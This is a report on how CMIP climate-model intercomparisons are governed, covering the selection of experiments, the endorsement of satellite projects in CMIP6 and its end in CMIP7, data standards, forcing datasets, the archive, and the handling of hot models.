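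The Panel's core members choose the core experiments, with advice from the centres and the satellite projects. According to CMIP (2024), WGCM endorsed the DECK additions in March 2024, six months after the Panel had confirmed them. By then, two consultation documents had presented the additions to the centres as settled. In 2014, by contrast, the modelling groups attended the Grainau meeting before WGCM made its final decision. The quicker procedure did little harm this time because the additions were familiar and needed little computing time. A more demanding requirement would need something closer to the Grainau meeting, since the centres would have to find the computing time.

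The Panel can also adjust details without starting a new phase. Dunne and colleagues expect modest changes to the protocol and promise to keep every version public. If WGCM lost its deciding role in the recent reorganisation, ESMO will presumably have to approve the next larger change.

### Who chose the Assessment Fast Track

The experiments in the optional Assessment Fast Track come from ten satellite projects and include future scenarios, historical runs with only one cause of warming or cooling, and a simulation of the warm climate 127,000 years ago.

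A task team on ensemble design drew up the first list in 2023 after talking to its stakeholder group and the leaders of satellite projects. It presented the list to the Panel's core members that September. Modelling centres commented on a first version in late 2023, and both the centres and the wider community commented on a second in early 2024. The Panel then made a final recommendation, which WGCM endorsed at its March meeting in Hamburg. The centres' second-round comments were due on 6 March and the meeting began on 20 March, so the Panel had only two weeks to deal with them.

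The consultation changed the list. The project on aerosols and chemistry cut from 17 to six its proposed experiments that each isolate one pollutant or gas. Its share of the computing fell from 2,225 simulated years to fewer than 1,400. The estimate for the whole package, including the DECK, fell from about 8,300 years to about 7,500. For comparison, the UK's Met Office contributed 60,000 years to CMIP6.

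The Panel added a run with half the pre-industrial CO2, which respondents had suggested. The run helps test whether a model with high sensitivity could also reproduce the last ice age. The Panel did not add a late proposal for experiments on tipping points, such as the loss of the Amazon rainforest, because it considered them not developed enough. It asked for comments on these experiments anyway, but they are not in the final design.

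The criteria are less clear than those for the DECK. The two consultation documents justify individual experiments by their use in earlier IPCC reports, their relevance to policy, the size of the uncertainty they address or their value for calibrating simpler models. Dunne and colleagues call the experiments a priority and link most of them to four research questions, on ocean warming patterns, dangerous weather, the carbon and water cycles, and tipping points. These are scientific priorities, yet both consultation documents state that the selection "does not reflect scientific prioritisation of experiments on any basis apart from timeline". The disclaimer was probably meant to reassure the projects whose experiments were left out. A published ranking against stated criteria would have made the priorities easier to challenge.

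Some centres challenged them. In CMIP's *Fast Track v1 survey analysis*, one respondent warned that an experiment's heavy use in the last IPCC report is a poor guide to what the next report will need. The analysis also records a request for more new experiments on emerging issues and more repeat runs of the scenarios. CMIP's *Fast Track v2 modelling analysis*, from the second round, reports some praise for the Panel's restraint in choosing a limited number of experiments. One centre wanted guidance on how many models each experiment needs, so that centres could divide up the work.

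The open consultation attracted 21 individuals and 21 organisations. The CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (2024) reports a poor response from WCRP's own core projects. Nine satellite projects replied as organisations, and five of them had experiments of their own on the list. Their knowledge was useful, but they were not neutral judges of which experiments to cut.

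The Fast Track is optional, which gives centres some protection against an overlong list, but less than it seems. During CMIP6, centres were eager to finish everything in time for the IPCC, even when they were not required to. One respondent to the first survey expected the Fast Track to define CMIP7 to some extent. If so, the Panel's recommendations will affect how centres use their computing time almost as much as its requirements do.

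## Endorsing satellite projects in CMIP6 and the end of endorsement in CMIP7

All the CMIP6 experiments outside the core came from satellite projects, which are specialised intercomparisons that build on the core. The CMIP Panel and WGCM's two co-chairs decided which projects to admit, a step they called endorsement. They endorsed 21 projects in 2015 and two more later. For CMIP7 the Panel has stopped endorsing projects, although it still selects some of their experiments for the Assessment Fast Track.

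### One application from start to finish

The Flux-Anomaly-Forced Model Intercomparison Project (FAFMIP) came close to missing endorsement. It studies how the ocean responds when extra CO2 changes the flows of heat, fresh water and momentum at its surface. Models disagree about this response, and therefore about how much heat the ocean will take up and where sea level will rise most. FAFMIP's organisers wanted every centre to impose the same changes on its model ocean, so that any remaining disagreement would come from the ocean models. The essential experiments were three 70-year runs, a small amount of simulation by CMIP's standards.

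On 28 July 2014 the Panel published its first application form, WCRP's *Application for CMIP6-Endorsed MIPs* (2014). Applications were due by mid-September, in time for WGCM's October meeting in Grainau. Participants there thought FAFMIP was a very promising idea with a compact design. But few modelling centres had shown interest, perhaps because the project was new to them, which raised doubts about whether it should be endorsed. The meeting also settled ten criteria for endorsement, one of which required commitments from about eight centres.

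Project leaders then had until 29 November to revise their applications and harmonise them with the others, mainly by finding experiments that overlapped or that two projects could share. On 8 December the Panel sent the revised applications for review to WGCM, other WCRP groups, the modelling centres and the leaders of all the competing projects. It planned to give each applicant a synthesis of the comments by mid-February 2015. The Panel had the final proposals by 8 April and meant to decide that month, but it did not announce the 21 endorsements until 20 August, according to CMIP's log of the process.

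FAFMIP was one of the 21 endorsed projects. Eyring (2016), in *Overview Status CMIP6-Endorsed MIPs*, reported to WGCM that by November 2016 ten centres intended to run FAFMIP's experiments and five groups had already tested the design on older models. FAFMIP and the geoengineering project tied for the fewest centres of any endorsed project, while ScenarioMIP had the most, with 26.

### The ten criteria

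WCRP's revised application form, *Application for CMIP6-Endorsed MIPs* (version of 10 November 2014), lists the criteria that WGCM had agreed. All but one, which is a formality, fall into four groups by purpose.

| Purpose | What a project had to do |
|---|---|
| Scientific value | Address at least one of CMIP6's main science questions |
| Scientific value | Propose well-defined experiments, ranked in tiers, that are useful to run on many models and do not overlap with others in CMIP6 |
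| Commitment from centres | Show that more than one modelling group had already run each first-tier experiment, unless it differed only slightly from an established one |
| Commitment from centres | Find about eight centres willing to run all the first-tier experiments and supply the output needed to answer at least one of the project's questions |
| Fit with the core | Connect its experiments to the DECK and the historical simulation |
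| Fit with the core | Adopt CMIP's data standards and conventions |
| Duty to analyse | Present a plan for using all the experiments, with relevant observations, to evaluate the models and answer its questions |
| Duty to analyse | Publish a paper on its experimental design in a special journal issue |
| Duty to analyse | Consider writing up the results jointly with the modelling groups |
| Formality | Complete the application questionnaire |

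CMIP6 had three main science questions: how the Earth responds to changes such as rising CO2, where systematic errors in models come from and what effects they have, and how to assess future climate despite natural variability and uncertain emissions. These questions are so broad that few serious proposals could have failed the first test for endorsement, which was to address at least one of them.

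The criteria on commitment were more demanding. If more than one group tries an experiment first, they can find a flaw in the design before a dozen centres have used computing time on it. The threshold of eight made it likely that a project would have enough models for a useful comparison. But nobody at Grainau had a clear rationale for that number, and some participants wanted a higher one for certain projects. Both criteria favoured established experiments over new ones, as FAFMIP's early difficulties showed.

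The duty to analyse protects the centres, which could otherwise spend months on simulations that nobody studies. Its last part is the weakest, because a project only had to "consider" sharing authorship with the people who had run its experiments.

The Panel had planned to be stricter. Under the July form, it would first decide whether to endorse a project and then judge each experiment separately. According to the form, CMIP6 might include none of an endorsed project's experiments, because the Panel wanted fewer experiments in total than in CMIP5. Participants at Grainau reached a consensus that this was too fine-grained, and WGCM merged the two sets of criteria into one. The November form still allowed the Panel to judge experiments, but it omitted the warning and the stated aim of reducing the total. Participants also agreed that the criteria would serve mainly as guidance. In practice,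 a project needed a complete application and a reasonable number of committed centres.

### Tiers and the price of joining

A tier is a level of priority within a project. A centre that joined a project was expected to run all of its first-tier experiments, or at least all those for one of its science questions, and could then choose freely from the lower tiers. The centre also had to run the DECK and the historical simulation with each model version it used.

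HighResMIP, the project on high-resolution modelling, shows why dividing experiments into tiers matters. Its first tier uses only the atmosphere model and covers 1950 to 2014. The second adds the ocean and continues to 2050, and the third extends the atmosphere-only run beyond 2014. Weather forecasting centres could take part because the first tier needs no ocean model.

Tiers were necessary because the projects had asked for far too much. At Grainau, 13 proposals on the climate's response to forcing requested a total of 310 experiments and 25,000 simulated years, of which 174 experiments and about 11,000 years were marked as top priority. According to WCRP's minutes of the meeting, this was probably five times what the modelling groups could support. Germany's Max Planck Institute, for example, expected to simulate about 7,000 years for the whole of CMIP6. Established projects had mostly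 set clear priorities, while newer ones tended to be more ambitious.

The threshold of eight centres gave projects a reason to cut their first tier, because more centres will join if it needs less computing time. The French centre CNRM suggested that the project on the causes of past warming reduce its first tier to a minimum so that more groups would join. Others at the meeting warned against shortening experiments merely to win endorsement. Too few repeat runs can leave a small effect hidden in natural variability, so a project that saved computing time this way could fail to get a clear answer even with many participants.

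An endorsed project could make full use of the Earth System Grid Federation, the shared archive, and could add the variables it needed to the common data request. Any group could publish simulations through the archive, but only those the Panel had endorsed counted as CMIP6. Centres could cite the CMIP6 name when they asked their funders for computing time. The Panel expected projects to release their output on the same terms as other CMIP data, which for most centres meant unrestricted use, and to explain any objection to those terms.

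### Who decided and who was left out

The Panel's five members and WGCM's two co-chairs made the decision. Some had ties to the applicants. Gerald Meehl of the Panel had presented the proposal at Grainau for predicting climate a decade ahead, and by 2016 WGCM co-chair Sandrine Bony was on the committee of CFMIP, the cloud feedback project. Participants at Grainau had raised this problem and called for transparency and objective criteria, but the minutes contain no rule requiring people with such ties to step aside. The outside review helped, although many of the reviewers led rival projects or worked for centres that had joined one.

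The number of applicants is uncertain because the process had no single closing date. The Grainau minutes list about 24 projects that had applied or were being discussed as candidates. The Panel endorsed 21 projects in August 2015, including 19 of those in the minutes. The other two, on ocean models and sea ice, joined the process later. The organisers of a project on ocean waves decided not to apply because their model was not mature enough.

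Five of the 24 are missing from the list of endorsed projects. One, on ocean chemistry, merged with the new ocean project. Another, nonlinMIP, studied whether the climate responds in proportion to the amount of CO2. Like FAFMIP, it had clear goals but little support from the centres. CFMIP seems to have absorbed it. By 2016, CFMIP's plans included experiments that double or halve CO2, and its leaders presented nonlinMIP research as part of their own programme.

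It is unclear what happened to the remaining three. Participants had suggested that two of them share experiments with larger projects, so they may have merged as well. CMIP's log lists endorsements but not refusals, so it is impossible to tell a rejected project from one that withdrew. Still, the Panel cannot have rejected more than a few.

Of the two later additions, one studies the removal of CO2 from the air and the other studies polar amplification, the tendency of the poles to warm faster than the rest of the planet. Both appear in WCRP's *Overview CMIP6-Endorsed MIPs*, which has 23 entries, but not among the 21 projects that Eyring presented at a meeting in November 2016. The Panel must have admitted them after that meeting, more than a year after the main decision. Dunne and colleagues give the final number as 22, perhaps because one of the 23 entries is an advisory board on climate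 impacts, which runs no experiments.

### Journal review after endorsement

Each endorsed project still had to describe its experiments in detail in a special issue of the journal *Geoscientific Model Development*. These papers and the overview of the core defined CMIP6. At least two referees reviewed each paper, the Panel also reviewed most of them, and other scientists could comment.

By early November 2016 the journal had published the main papers of 14 projects and accepted four more, while the other three were still under review. Because the projects had already been endorsed, referees could improve a design but were unlikely to keep a weak project out. This order saved time, but the schedule was still tight. Six European groups planned to start the HighResMIP simulations by the end of 2016, only weeks after the journal had accepted the paper describing them.

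A journal article is also hard to update once centres discover that an instruction is ambiguous. In *Status of CMIP-endorsed MIP documentation*, Pincus later collected project leaders' views on what had worked. His brief included whether CMIP7 needed a more flexible system for updating the documentation.

### Why the Panel stopped endorsing

CMIP's guide for project organisers, *Model Intercomparison Projects (MIPs)*, now states that the Panel will not endorse projects in future. Dunne and colleagues count it as a success that endorsement opened CMIP to new fields and new groups of scientists. The main reason they give for ending it is that it tied all the projects to one timetable. The forcing datasets, the experiments and the data request had to be ready together, so a delay in one could hold up the rest.

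The other problem was the burden on the centres. Projects were optional, but CMIP presented their requirements as one package, and centres came to see it as a single enormous request. They also wanted to finish in time for the IPCC, which increased the pressure. The Panel hoped that ending endorsement would free both centres and projects from having to deliver on any single timeline.

These reasons are convincing about the timetable but less so about the burden, because the Panel could have endorsed fewer projects. It had found in 2014 that requests far exceeded capacity, and it had the authority to cut them, but it asked the projects to set priorities and then admitted nearly all of them. That was understandable, since the Panel's members were volunteers who would have had to reject colleagues' work, in some cases work they were involved in themselves. Ending endorsement also spared the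 Panel that choice, though Dunne and colleagues do not give this as a reason.

### Registration and advice

Projects now register with CMIP instead of applying for endorsement. The organisers fill in a form with a summary of the project, its stage of development and at least one scientific and one technical contact. There is no deadline. CMIP's *Launch of MIP registration* states that registration is not endorsement and is meant to reduce duplication, help projects collaborate and inform the design of CMIP7.

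The Panel also publishes advice in *Best Practices for MIPs* (2024), and many of its ten recommendations are old criteria in a milder form. A project should still rank its experiments in tiers, publish a description for peer review and avoid repeating earlier work. It should test its experiments on at least one model, whereas CMIP6 generally required more than one group to have run them. The threshold of eight centres has gone, and organisers need only approach centres early to secure "sufficient commitments". New advice includes stating a clear hypothesis and considering geography, gender and career stage when choosing leaders.

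CMIP tried a middle course with CMIP6Plus, an interim phase for projects that began after CMIP6 but could not wait for CMIP7. Modelling groups had asked for continuing support, and CMIP (2023) intended the phase to run independently of the IPCC's timetable. To register, a project declares its plans, discusses them with the panels, and then enters its experiments and variables in the technical system. During the discussion, the organisers must confirm that enough centres are interested, that a data server has room for the output, and that they have identified overlaps with other projects. These requirements are close to the old endorsement tests, but CMIP has no centrally funded archive for this phase. Participants must therefore make sure that storage is paid for, and a project that passes every scientific test can still fail for lack of disk space.

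### Whether CMIP needs a gatekeeper

The case for endorsement is that it made projects compare plans with their rivals, decide which experiments mattered most and find enough participants before they could ask centres for computing time. FAFMIP's leaders had a strong incentive to recruit more centres, and they succeeded. A centre with limited staff could also use the list of endorsed projects to narrow its choices. Today it can choose from about 40 projects and must judge their quality itself from only a registration entry and perhaps a published paper.

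However, endorsement was a poor way to limit the total amount of work, since so few applicants were rejected. It may have increased the work, because centres felt pressure to support projects that carried the CMIP6 name. It also suited some research badly, because work on a question that arose mid-phase had to wait for the Panel's next review. Projects can now register at any time and set their own pace.

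On balance the Panel was probably right to stop endorsing whole projects, but dropping the minimum number of centres has a drawback. Advice can encourage good design, but it can't stop organisers from launching a comparison with three models and drawing broad conclusions from it, so referees and readers will have to notice the problem afterwards.

The Panel also keeps a narrower gatekeeping role. Dunne and colleagues describe the change as a switch from endorsing a broad suite of projects to endorsing a targeted set of experiments, the Assessment Fast Track. This revives the July 2014 form's idea of judging experiments one at a time, which WGCM had dropped as too fine-grained.

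Selection for the Fast Track brings some of the advantages that endorsement used to bring. The selected experiments are included in the harmonised data request, which CMIP prepared for them through a long consultation. Other projects can submit their own requests only after the initial phase of fast-track production, according to CMIP (2026). Those requests must meet technical requirements but will not be harmonised in the same way. This gives the projects more freedom, but they will compete for the attention of centres that have already committed much of their computing time.

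Established projects have done best under the new system. All ten projects that supply fast-track experiments were endorsed in CMIP6, although the one on land models was endorsed as part of a larger project. The other 13 on the CMIP6 list, including FAFMIP, supply none. Experiments that double and halve CO2, similar to nonlinMIP's, entered the fast track through CFMIP. An experiment can therefore be included without a project of its own, but it helps to have an established project as sponsor.

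An applicant in 2014 could read ten criteria and see roughly where a proposal fell short, but teams whose projects were left out of the Fast Track have no such list to appeal to. If the Panel assembles more sets like the Fast Track, as Dunne and colleagues expect, it should publish the criteria before it asks for proposals.

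## How the panels get their rules followed without legal power

No modelling centre has to take part in CMIP, and the panels cannot punish one that ignores their instructions. But they can set conditions for entry to the shared archive, and many researchers would probably not use the results of a centre that stayed out of it. Centres therefore comply closely with any rule that software can check in a file. The panels have much less control over which simulations a centre runs and which results it saves.

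### What a centre must do before it can publish

A centre first registers its institution and model in CMIP's controlled vocabularies, which are fixed lists of permitted names. File names, folders and the archive's search tool depend on these names, so output from an unregistered model cannot be archived. The infrastructure panel also requires the centre to supply a standard model description, which a reviewer must accept. CMIP argues in its guidance for modellers that the descriptions are only truly valuable if every model has one.

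The centre then converts its output to the common format and runs a checking program. A file that fails a mandatory check is invalid, but a warning does not block it. CMIP7 adds a requirement that files be laid out internally so users can read part of a file online without downloading all of it. In February 2026 CMIP warned centres that non-compliant data could disappear from the archive's search indices.

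Much of the compliance comes from free software, which probably makes following the standard easier for most centres than working around it. Centres that use the recommended conversion program, CMOR, can expect their files to comply, and another tool corrects the files' internal layout.

No comparable check enforces the rule that every model must run the core experiments. CMIP's guidance calls the DECK experiments "required" in one place but only encourages centres to contribute them in another. The conditions for publication concern registration, documentation and file format, so a centre could apparently publish one simulation without finishing the core experiments. In practice, centres have their own reasons to run them. The team behind E3SM, the US Department of Energy's climate model, says it always produces the DECK experiments for CMIP.

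In October 2025 a CMIP task team proposed requiring centres to report basic figures on the energy their simulations use. By February 2026 it only "strongly recommended" reporting them. The archive does not check for these figures and publication does not depend on them, so the team could do little to enforce a requirement.

Strict checks also take up reviewers' time. No centre can publish until reviewers approve its model description, and in June 2026 the project office was asking for more volunteers to spend about half an hour a week on reviews.

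### Why modelling groups wanted an infrastructure panel

The infrastructure panel began with a 2013 letter to WGCM from a group of concerned individuals, according to WCRP's *WGCM Infrastructure Panel*. *Oversight and Governance of Standards for Model Intercomparison Projects and Related Activities* (Balaji, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) sets out the reasoning.

CMIP's data standards had grown out of voluntary work. A few people had personally tried to persuade the organisers of new projects associated with CMIP to follow the conventions of CMIP5, but these projects were a rapidly growing "cottage industry", and some interested only small groups of researchers. If each project set its own technical requirements, a modelling centre that joined ten of them might have to prepare its data in ten ways. Balaji and colleagues expected this to overwhelm the centres first and then harm researchers,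 who would have to work with inconsistent files.

They proposed a panel that would give the modelling groups, through WGCM, "some internal control over the technical requirements" of the projects. Under its original terms of reference, the panel would review every project's specifications and endorse those that fitted the common standards. The rules would therefore restrain the satellite projects as well as the centres, and the centres would face one set of technical demands instead of many. WGCM agreed that the panel would help and approved its terms of reference.

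CMIP's list of current and former members shows that all eight people who drafted the proposal joined the panel in 2014. They knew the problem well, but their joining also meant that the advocates of common standards now set them. They had warned that the work would take more than a modest amount of time and need secure funding, but the members are still unpaid.

### One rule from complaint to file check

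CMIP7 asks every centre to save the same small set of output variables, such as monthly rainfall, from every experiment. The history of this rule shows how much influence the panels have.

In CMIP's first two phases, centres supplied about 30 variables. By CMIP6, the data request listed 2,063 variables across 322 experiments (Mackallah, Juckes and colleagues, *CMIP7 Data Request*, 2026). A March 2022 survey revealed two conflicts, which CMIP's guide to the later public consultation, *Harmonised Thematic Variables* (2024), calls significant tensions. Data users wanted more variables, while the centres that produced them were struggling with the size of the request. Some respondents wanted fewer updates to the list, while others wanted more. Respondents suggested concentrating on a small common set for the most important simulations.

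A task team of about 19 people turned this suggestion into a proposal, and the CMIP Panel approved it in July 2023. The new request would have a core of baseline variables, a larger harmonised part agreed through consultation, and a later part that satellite projects could add to more freely. A separate group chose 135 baseline variables, partly based on which CMIP6 variables centres had published and researchers had downloaded most. Centres should supply 97 of them from every experiment. The other 38 take up much more storage, so CMIP requests them only when clearly justified.

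The harmonised part was more contentious because it covered everything else that users wanted. CMIP used open calls to recruit five teams of authors, each covering one field, such as the atmosphere or the effects of climate change on society. From August 2024 anyone could propose a variable. The teams judged each proposal by what data it requested, why the data were a priority, who would use them and how. They could accept it, reject it or refer it to a group that covered all five fields. CMIP promised to publish each decision and its justification beside the proposal, which is more than it promises for the panels' own decision log.

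The centres reviewed drafts in two further rounds, which ended in March 2025. Their failure to follow some CMIP6 requests also influenced the new one. To limit the volume of data, CMIP6 had often requested a variable for only a few years of a simulation. Many centres saved the variable for the whole simulation or not at all, because producing it for a short period took extra work. The task team relaxed the rule instead of trying to enforce it. It proposed that only the requests with the most data should specify a short period, and in the end only five did.

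Centres began using the request for CMIP7 production with the version released in July 2025. CMIP converts the request into tables that CMOR reads when it writes the files, so a centre that saves a baseline variable must give it the prescribed name, units and description. The file check does not force the centre to save the variable. A centre can also choose among 45 packages beyond the baseline set, each of which links variables and experiments to a scientific purpose and ranks the variables by priority.

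Centres use this freedom to submit only some of the requested variables. In its earlier simulation campaigns, the E3SM team submitted around 130 variables per coupled simulation, roughly as many as the new baseline set contains. The team plans to contribute many more from the next version of the model, according to E3SM's *CMIP7 Data Request*. Mackallah and colleagues report that the vast majority of requested variables still reach the archive, presumably because different centres choose different parts of the list.

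After the consultation, the request was still about the same size as in CMIP6, so the users kept most of what they wanted, while the producers gained clearer priorities and reasons. Respondents who had asked for fewer updates got less of what they wanted. The task team planned three releases but had published ten by July 2026, although most of the later ones only corrected details. The task team's co-chairs and the project office jointly decided which corrections to include, so the office has some influence over technical content even though it has no vote on the science.

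### Official inputs from an informal consortium

CMIP also decides which forcing datasets count as official. PCMDI, a climate modelling programme at Livermore, keeps a public register, *input4MIPs source id CMIP7*, that shows the status of each version and any faults found after its release. A centre that uses different data can still run its model, but its results are harder to compare with the rest. CMIP wants centres to document such changes, but in June 2026 it was still discussing where and how.

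An error in the ozone data tested the panels' influence in February 2026. After a member of the community noticed a jump between the pre-industrial ozone values and the start of the historical ones, the providers released a corrected version with about 10% more ozone in the historical period. The CMIP Panel's co-chairs recommended that centres using the dataset re-run their control, historical and other affected core simulations "if possible". Four days later CMIP revised part of the advice and told centres to use the older version for the control simulation.

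The co-chairs had good reason not to demand more. A historical simulation covers 172 years, and about 14 centres had planned to deliver theirs, along with two future scenarios, by July. An order to start again could have delayed those centres, and some might have ignored it. But some CMIP7 historical simulations may now differ from others because of the ozone data, and common inputs are meant to prevent such differences.

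CMIP has even less control over the supply of the datasets. In March 2025 it described their producers as an "informal consortium" and told the JSC that it wanted to secure a mandate for regular updates. Options included working through WMO's commission for infrastructure and copying the governance of WMO's annual-to-decadal climate forecasts, which come under its commission for services. According to WCRP, the JSC agreed in May to establish a WMO mandate that would help attract lasting funding, and set the 80th session of WMO's Executive Council as the target. The list of actions and decisions from the JSC's April 2026 meeting does not mention the mandate, but Dunne reported there on a Copernicus tender to support extensions of the historical data.

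The arrangement has already caused delays. CMIP had expected the inputs for its two priority scenarios by January 2026, but the last of them arrived in mid-April, because the ozone and nitrogen datasets depended on others that were late. The organisers of ISIMIP, a project that studies the effects of climate change, needed the resulting simulations for the next IPCC report. They asked centres to share any finished historical runs early so that they could start preparing.

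### The missing agreement with the archive

The panels' strongest means of enforcement is the archive, but the Earth System Grid Federation (ESGF) runs it. In 2014 the infrastructure panel's founders wrote that WGCM expected the panel "to provide oversight" of the groups concerned with data infrastructure, including ESGF. The panel's 2024 terms of reference give it the more modest role of engaging with ESGF, coordinating funded projects when resources are available and arguing for sustained funding (WCRP, 2024).

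CMIP and ESGF cooperate mainly through shared membership and regular meetings. ESGF's two co-chairs are ex-officio members of the infrastructure panel, and by 2025 the panel's co-chairs were meeting them every month. This seems to work well for technical decisions, but it gives CMIP no assurance that a data server will stay open. In March 2025 CMIP warned that many servers were short of money and staff, which put open access to the data at risk. Other servers will copy only some of the data, so CMIP advises centres to keep their own backups.

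In May 2025 the JSC called for a more formal relationship with ESGF by its next annual session, but there was still no agreement when that session took place in April 2026. WCRP reports that the JSC then asked its leadership and secretariat to work with CMIP on two possible memoranda of understanding, one of them with the scenario modellers, before a follow-up meeting in the last quarter of the year. WCRP appears not to have announced a result by early December 2026.

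In May 2025 CMIP expected ESGF's new system for CMIP7 to be ready that July, but centres could not publish CMIP7 data through it until June 2026. A formal agreement might not have prevented the delay, because the centres were late too and had no data to publish in late 2025. But it could have set out each side's obligations and what would happen to the data if a server closed. An agreement that provided no money would still leave the archive dependent on its funders.

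### Plans for a regular data service

These weaknesses will matter more if CMIP starts delivering data on a fixed schedule. *Towards provision of regularly updated climate data* (Hewitt, Flato and colleagues, 2025) proposes what CMIP calls a "sustained mode". Governments and companies increasingly use CMIP data to assess climate risks, and most of these uses need only the historical simulations and future projections. They want consistent data at predictable times, while researchers need the freedom to change their experiments.

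The proposal would separate research from the regular delivery of simulations and projections. Each year, the inputs for the historical simulation would gain a year of data, and centres would extend their simulations to match. CMIP says it has until now updated these inputs only every five to seven years. New projections would come every five years, in step with the Global Stocktake, the review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. Centres would not need a new model for each round. Satellite projects would continue as research, while the regular deliveries would begin as a trial and could later become a "semi-operational activity" outside CMIP's research mandate.

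CMIP plans to start with the annual inputs and to create a Forcings Panel. In its March 2025 report, CMIP suggested that the panel could sit under ESMO, provide scientific guidance and oversee the new regular work. The informal consortium would then answer to a recognised committee, but a committee of volunteers could not make a laboratory finish a dataset on time or pay another laboratory to take over.

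There is a reasonable case for leaving research committees in charge, because their members understand the data and CMIP has already coordinated several large phases with mostly unpaid labour. An operational agency might also keep an outdated method because its customers want continuity. But the work on CMIP7 shows how difficult it would be for committees to keep to a fixed schedule. Mackallah and colleagues note that institutions have to volunteer key staff's time for decisions made outside their normal lines of management. A research project can tolerate a delay of several months when those staff are busy, but an annual service delayed that long would lose much of its value.

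Volunteer committees could probably govern the scientific side of the service by setting standards, choosing methods and deciding when an error justifies a new release. Production needs paid teams with contracts, deadlines and a backup for each essential supplier. Hewitt and colleagues, who include both co-chairs of the CMIP Panel, acknowledge that the service would need sustained funding but leave open how CMIP's governance should change to support it.

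## How disagreements about models and experiments are handled

CMIP probably has no formal procedure for settling a scientific dispute or hearing a complaint from a modelling centre. It relies on consultation, open publication and each centre's freedom to refuse to take part. This has worked reasonably well for designing experiments, but less well when some CMIP6 models warmed more than other evidence supports, because nobody was responsible for telling users what to do about those models.

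### The written procedure

The infrastructure panel's 2024 rules, which CMIP published, provide for arbitration only over appointments. Members who cannot agree on a shortlist can take the matter to WGCM and, if necessary, to ESMO's steering group. Under another clause, the leader of a task team is to inform the panel's co-chairs if the team is stuck or needs "adjudication", but the clause does not set out how the co-chairs should decide. Modelling centres cannot use either clause, and a centre that considers a data standard unworkable has no right under these rules to a hearing, a written answer or an appeal.

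The current rules of WGCM and the CMIP Panel probably also lack a procedure for settling disputes. According to a drafting note in the infrastructure panel's document, ESMO's groups need not change the standard clauses without a specific reason, so WGCM and the CMIP Panel had little cause to add one. WCRP's guidelines on writing terms of reference (WCRP, 2025) list twelve subjects to cover, from membership to carbon footprint, but settling disputes is not among them. WGCM's older terms, still online in WCRP's *WGCM overview*, do not mention complaints either.

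Under WCRP's code of conduct (WCRP, 2023), anyone who experiences harassment, bullying or discrimination can report it in writing to the head of the secretariat or the leaders of the JSC. A JSC member then asks the complainant how they wish to proceed. The code does not cover scientific disagreements, so critics in the 2026 scenario dispute probably had no formal way to complain.

### What settles most disagreements

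The panels mostly try to bring out disagreements while a design can still change. They survey the community, have task teams work out the details and ask the centres to comment on drafts. The dispute over data volume, for instance, led to a public consultation on every requested variable. If no consensus emerges, the panel can vote, but this settles only the panel's own position because the centres can ignore most of what the panel recommends.

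Since 2024, the infrastructure panel has also been able to delegate projects such as new software to named members, who set a goal and then test and revise the product at regular meetings. The whole panel must still reach a consensus before it announces the result. Delegation suits technical disagreements because people can often settle a dispute about software by trying it, whereas no test can settle whether an experiment deserves a centre's computing time.

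Journal review gives outsiders a way to object in public, although in CMIP6 it came after the Panel had already endorsed the projects.

A centre that loses an argument about an optional experiment can refuse to run it, which is the nearest thing CMIP has to an appeal. If enough centres refuse, the experiment fails for lack of models. However, the organisers cannot tell from a gap in the archive whether a centre found a flaw in the design or only ran out of computing time. Refusing also does nothing for a scientist who objects to another centre's model.

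### Correcting errors in the data

Data errors are usually easier to handle than disputes about design, because people tend to agree about an error once someone points it out. It is harder to decide who needs to know and how much work the centres should repeat, as the ozone error of February 2026 showed. The public register of forcing datasets records faults in the inputs. For model output, the infrastructure panel's rules list error-tracking systems and user-reported problems among the nine areas of expertise its members should cover. The rules also require the panel to do its technical work in public repositories, where anyone can follow the changes.

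People who have already used a faulty file need to hear when it is corrected. *Rapid Evaluation Framework for the CMIP7 Assessment Fast Track* (Hoffman, Hassler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the IPCC's data task group plans to help with this. The group wants every figure caption in the next IPCC report to include a reference that leads to a record of the exact files behind the figure. If a centre later withdraws a file, authors should be able to find the figures that depend on it.

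In March 2025 CMIP announced that it would close the CMIP6 archive to further publications on 7 April, to save scarce resources for CMIP7. A centre that now finds an error in its CMIP6 output can presumably still announce it, but may not be able to replace the file. This could matter because researchers will go on using CMIP6 data for years.

### The models that warmed too much

The most serious disagreement about CMIP6 concerned climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. *Advanced testing of low, medium and high ECS CMIP6 GCM simulations* (2022) reports sensitivities from 1.83 to 5.67 degrees across the models. The IPCC's 2021 physical science report gave a narrower likely range of 2.5 to 4 degrees, with a best estimate of 3. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist quoted in Climate Foresight's *The “hot model” problem*, said about 20% of models had a sensitivity of 5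 degrees or more.

These "hot models" were not necessarily crude. Deep South Challenge's *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024) lists two proposed causes: stronger cloud feedbacks and the way models represent aerosols. A cloud feedback adds to warming if, for example, a warmer atmosphere has fewer of the low clouds that reflect sunlight. Palm (2022) notes in *Climate simulations*, a NASA summary of research on the problem, that CMIP6 models treat ice, water and clouds with more sophistication than earlier models. Scientists expect models to converge as they become more realistic, but in the meantime improving one part can change the whole model's sensitivity.

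Most earlier assessments averaged the models with equal weight, a practice known as "model democracy". BloombergQuint's *Why Are Some Climate Models Running Red Hot?* reports that the IPCC ended this practice in 2021. The IPCC instead combined the models with evidence from past climates, measured temperatures, ocean heat and physical processes, and called the result "assessed" warming.

That helped anyone who needed a figure for global temperature. But a researcher studying floods in one river basin needs daily rainfall from individual models, which the IPCC's method did not supply. *How climate scientists should handle hot models*, a Carbon Brief guest post by scientists who had proposed a solution, describes this as a problem for research on local impacts, extremes and anything other than temperature.

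In *Climate simulations*, published in *Nature* in May 2022, Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues urged other researchers to follow the IPCC and stop treating all models equally. One option was to leave out models whose sensitivity, or whose warming at the time CO2 doubles, falls outside the IPCC's likely range. The other was to organise results by the amount of warming instead of by date. For example, a researcher could study rainfall at 2 degrees of warming, whether a model reached that point in 2040 or 2060. Hot models can stay in such a study because their main fault, warming too quickly, has little effect on the comparison.

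A small example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose five models have sensitivities of 2.5, 3.0, 3.0, 3.5 and 5.5 degrees.

| Method | Treatment of the 5.5-degree model | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | Counts as much as the others | 3.5 |
| Screening | Left out | 3.0 |
| Unequal weighting | Counts one-fifth as much as the others | 3.1 |

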